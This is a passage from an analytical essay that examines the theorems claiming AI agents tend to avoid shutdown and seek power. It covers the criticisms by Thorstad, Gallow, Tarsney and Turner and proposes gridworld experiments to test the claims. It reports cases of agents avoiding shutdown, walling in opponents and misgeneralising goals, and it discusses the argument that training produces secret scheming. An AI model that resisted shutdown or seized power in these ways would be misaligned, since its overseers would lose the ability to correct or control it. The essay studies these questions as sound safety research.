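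The best positive case is probably the Atari agents that Burda and colleagues rewarded only for surprise. These agents avoided dying without the usual incentive to survive. But the study used one kind of reward across many games, whereas a test of the theorem would use many different rewards in one game.

AlphaZero's preference for mobile pieces is weaker evidence. Its likelihood ratio is close to 1, because mobility helps win at chess whether or not it serves most other goals. An experimenter could reverse the reward, so that the program tried to get itself checkmated, and fit the weight for mobility again. A high weight under both rewards would be more informative than a high weight under either one alone.

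The same limitation applies to the hide-and-seek players that walled in their opponents and to GPT-4o's search for a password, because the tasks themselves favoured both behaviours. Imitation could also explain a language model's behaviour.

### From useful to pursued, and from survival to control

Some critics doubt that better experiments would support the conclusions people want to draw. An agent may not pursue what would help it, and Thorstad points to a further gap between pursuing power and pursuing it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Evidence that agents pursue some power doesn't automatically support that stronger claim.

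In 2024, Thorstad called one version of this problem premise shifting. The argument for catastrophe requires a claim about seizing power, but several of the theorems are about keeping options open or avoiding shutdown. Avoiding shutdown matters mostly as an answer to people who say we could switch off a dangerous system, and it doesn't show that the system would have been dangerous.

The two-door world illustrates the gap, since an agent that goes right takes nothing from anybody. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they write that they don't yet formally understand when policies that seek POWER disempower others.

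Tarsney gives an example in which one person's power doesn't reduce anyone else's. A group of friends is ordering pizza, and they are all so deferential that anyone who suggested different toppings would get them. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the order. Tarsney expects power to become at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer. The hide-and-seek players meet those conditions, but an Atari agent that avoids dying provides no evidence about rivalrous power.

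An experimenter could test the difference by adding a second agent to the two-door world, along with a lever that the first agent can pull to lock the second in the side room. In one version, the second agent can't affect the first. In another, it can close exits in the hall. An agent that merely keeps its options open has a reason to pull the lever only when the other agent can close exits. If it also pulled the lever when the other agent couldn't affect it, something other than option-keeping would be causing that behavior.

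Thorstad's *Dreamland* example is an objection to the counting itself. He replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most rearrangements of the rewards favour going there. In the two-door world, replacing exit 1 with ten sheep-counting rooms would make the left door optimal in 10 cases out of 13.

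Defenders of the theory can accept this, but then an engineer can apparently remove the danger by building a Dreamland. Or they can reply that a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting rooms alike, so the number of rooms doesn't predict its behaviour. I think the second reply is better, but it means the theorem's prediction depends on how the world is divided into states. A researcher then has to show that the agents' goals distinguish between the states being counted. They could test this by adding nearly identical rooms and retraining. If people gave the same rewards for all the rooms, the share of agents going left shouldn't rise.

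Another of Thorstad's examples concerns how likely each rearrangement is. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have become one. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 raises the share of rearrangements that favour a crime from half to three quarters, but it doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit one.

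This directly challenges the assumption about exceptional goals. Designers choose rewards for a purpose, and the 2024 paper objects that the theorems don't account for their judgement. Turner and colleagues respond in part by suggesting that it may be hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad wants an argument that this is hard, which the theorems don't provide. Surveying the rewards people actually write would help more than counting permutations again.

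Thorstad's argument is weaker when it uses conversation to show that language models won't misgeneralise their goals. Thorstad cites GPT-4o's answer that collecting keys and never opening the chests would be counterproductive. Giving that answer doesn't guarantee that a model will act accordingly. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested sometimes picked up a key it had no use for. A fair test has to put the model in the situation and count its actions.

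### More choices without more power

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, assumes for the sake of argument that an AI system's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Each complete way the world could go gets an independent random value, distributed symmetrically around the same average. In any one-off decision, such an agent is then as likely to prefer act A to act B as B to A.

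That is consistent with the theorems, because one result compares individual plans and the other compares first moves. A random agent is equally likely to prefer "go left and take exit 1" or "go right and take exit 3". But three of the four plans begin by going right, so if the plans' values are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, the best plan begins by going right 75 per cent of the time.

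Gallow agrees that there is some bias towards acts that allow more choices later, and finds two other biases, towards preserving one's present desires and towards leaving less to chance. To illustrate the bias against chance, suppose an agent chooses between two certain outcomes and a coin toss between two further outcomes, with all four values drawn from a bell curve. The agent chooses the coin toss about 30 per cent of the time and each certain outcome about 35 per cent, because the coin toss is worth the average of its two outcomes, and an average of two values is less likely than a single value to be extremely high.

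None of these biases is a general preference for survival, resources or power. A novel and disruptive agent might leave more to chance by staying alive than by ending its life. Thorstad notes, in discussing Gallow's argument, that eliminating people might also reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to deal with. Researchers should therefore state which of these preferences a behavioural test measures. An agent that turns right to reach three exits has shown a preference for later choices, but researchers would need another experiment to learn what it would do to gain money or control over people.

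Gallow also points out that something useful may not be worth the time and risk of pursuing it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many aims, but trying to become one would be a poor plan for that reason. An agent that wants to deliver milk as soon as possible would only delay the delivery by gathering resources first. In the two-door world, a long corridor before the hall likewise gives an impatient agent a reason not to go there.

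Theorists can define power so that having more of it never makes an agent worse off. Gallow considers this claim true but uninteresting, since the same is true of free birthday candles. Tarsney replies that a simple result can still matter, because an agent will accept some loss or risk to reach a position with strictly better prospects. How much an agent will give up or risk is therefore a better measurement than which option it chooses, and the dangerous door is one way to measure this.

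It is less clear how far the result extends to long sequences of choices. A reader argued online that most random desires would make early control valuable because the agent could use it later. Gallow replied that they were "not at all confident" what randomly sampled desires would favour in the decision under discussion. Tarsney concludes that the theory is only partly vindicated, and does not claim that the goals of real systems are anything like random. Tarsney also leaves open that such systems might be directly averse to seeking power.

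### Turner's own doubts

The sharpest criticism comes from Turner, the theorems' lead author. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) calls the two papers "irrelevant counting arguments" and regrets spending thousands of hours on power-seeking theorems because of a mistaken idea that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking agents. In modern training methods, reward controls how strongly each experience changes the network, and it need not become the network's goal.

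The essay mainly disputes the claim that, because scheming is compatible with more goals than honesty is, ordinary training will probably produce AI systems that secretly scheme. Turner answers with an analogy from a draft by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. Suppose a network learns to add four-digit numbers from a set of examples. It could fit all the examples and still give any of roughly 20,000 answers to each sum it hasn't seen, so almost every function that fits the examples is useless on new sums. Trained networks do learn to add, even though simply counting these functions would lead us to predict that they never would.

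The analogy shows that we can't predict the result of training by counting the functions compatible with it. A better argument would have to account for how many settings of the network's weights produce each function, and how training moves among them. Turner doubts that anyone understands this well enough to support such an argument.

This objection is more serious for some uses of the theorems than for others. In the population test, the experimenter chooses the rewards and the agents act where they trained, so it makes no difference whether an agent wants reward, wants to be beyond exit 3 or has no goal at all, as long as it reliably goes where the reward is. The objection applies fully when someone counts the goals an agent might have *learned* and uses the count to predict what it will do somewhere new.

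Turner's essay is also limited to systems trained mainly to predict text, with a little feedback from people afterwards, and excludes systems that people deliberately train to be autonomous. A commenter asked about training AI systems for a very long time on the outcomes of varied tasks, until they learned to pursue goals in many circumstances. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, because training for agency might well produce it, but didn't think it would necessarily lead to disaster.

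Krakovna and Kramar had already tried to bring training into the theory by counting the training-compatible goals that favour avoiding shutdown. This answers the complaint that the original theorems ignore training, but not the analogy with addition, because they assume that training is equally likely to pick any goal that fits. Under the same assumption, each function that fits the examples but fails on new sums would be as likely to be learned as addition itself. Their proof also assumes that the agent acts optimally on its goal in the new situation, which the XLand agent at the chasm did not do.

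Krakovna and Kramar present these as simplifying assumptions and call for research into how likely they are to hold. A researcher could do a small version of this research by training 40 agents in 40 different buildings, each with its own reward, then placing them all in a new building with an off switch behind one door and three permanent exits behind the other. The switch would be on the left in half the tests and on the right in the other half, to cancel out any habit of turning one way. The appearance of the doors should vary too, because an agent might head for whatever looks most like its old goal.

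If the assumptions held, we would expect about 30 or more of the agents to avoid the switch. If the agents chose doors at random, about 20 would avoid it. A result near 20 would suggest that at least one assumption fails for agents of this kind. A result of 30 or more would support the prediction, and repeating the test with one exit and then ten would show whether the number of exits affected the result. Testing extra copies of an agent trained in the same building would provide little extra evidence, since they would probably share the same quirks.
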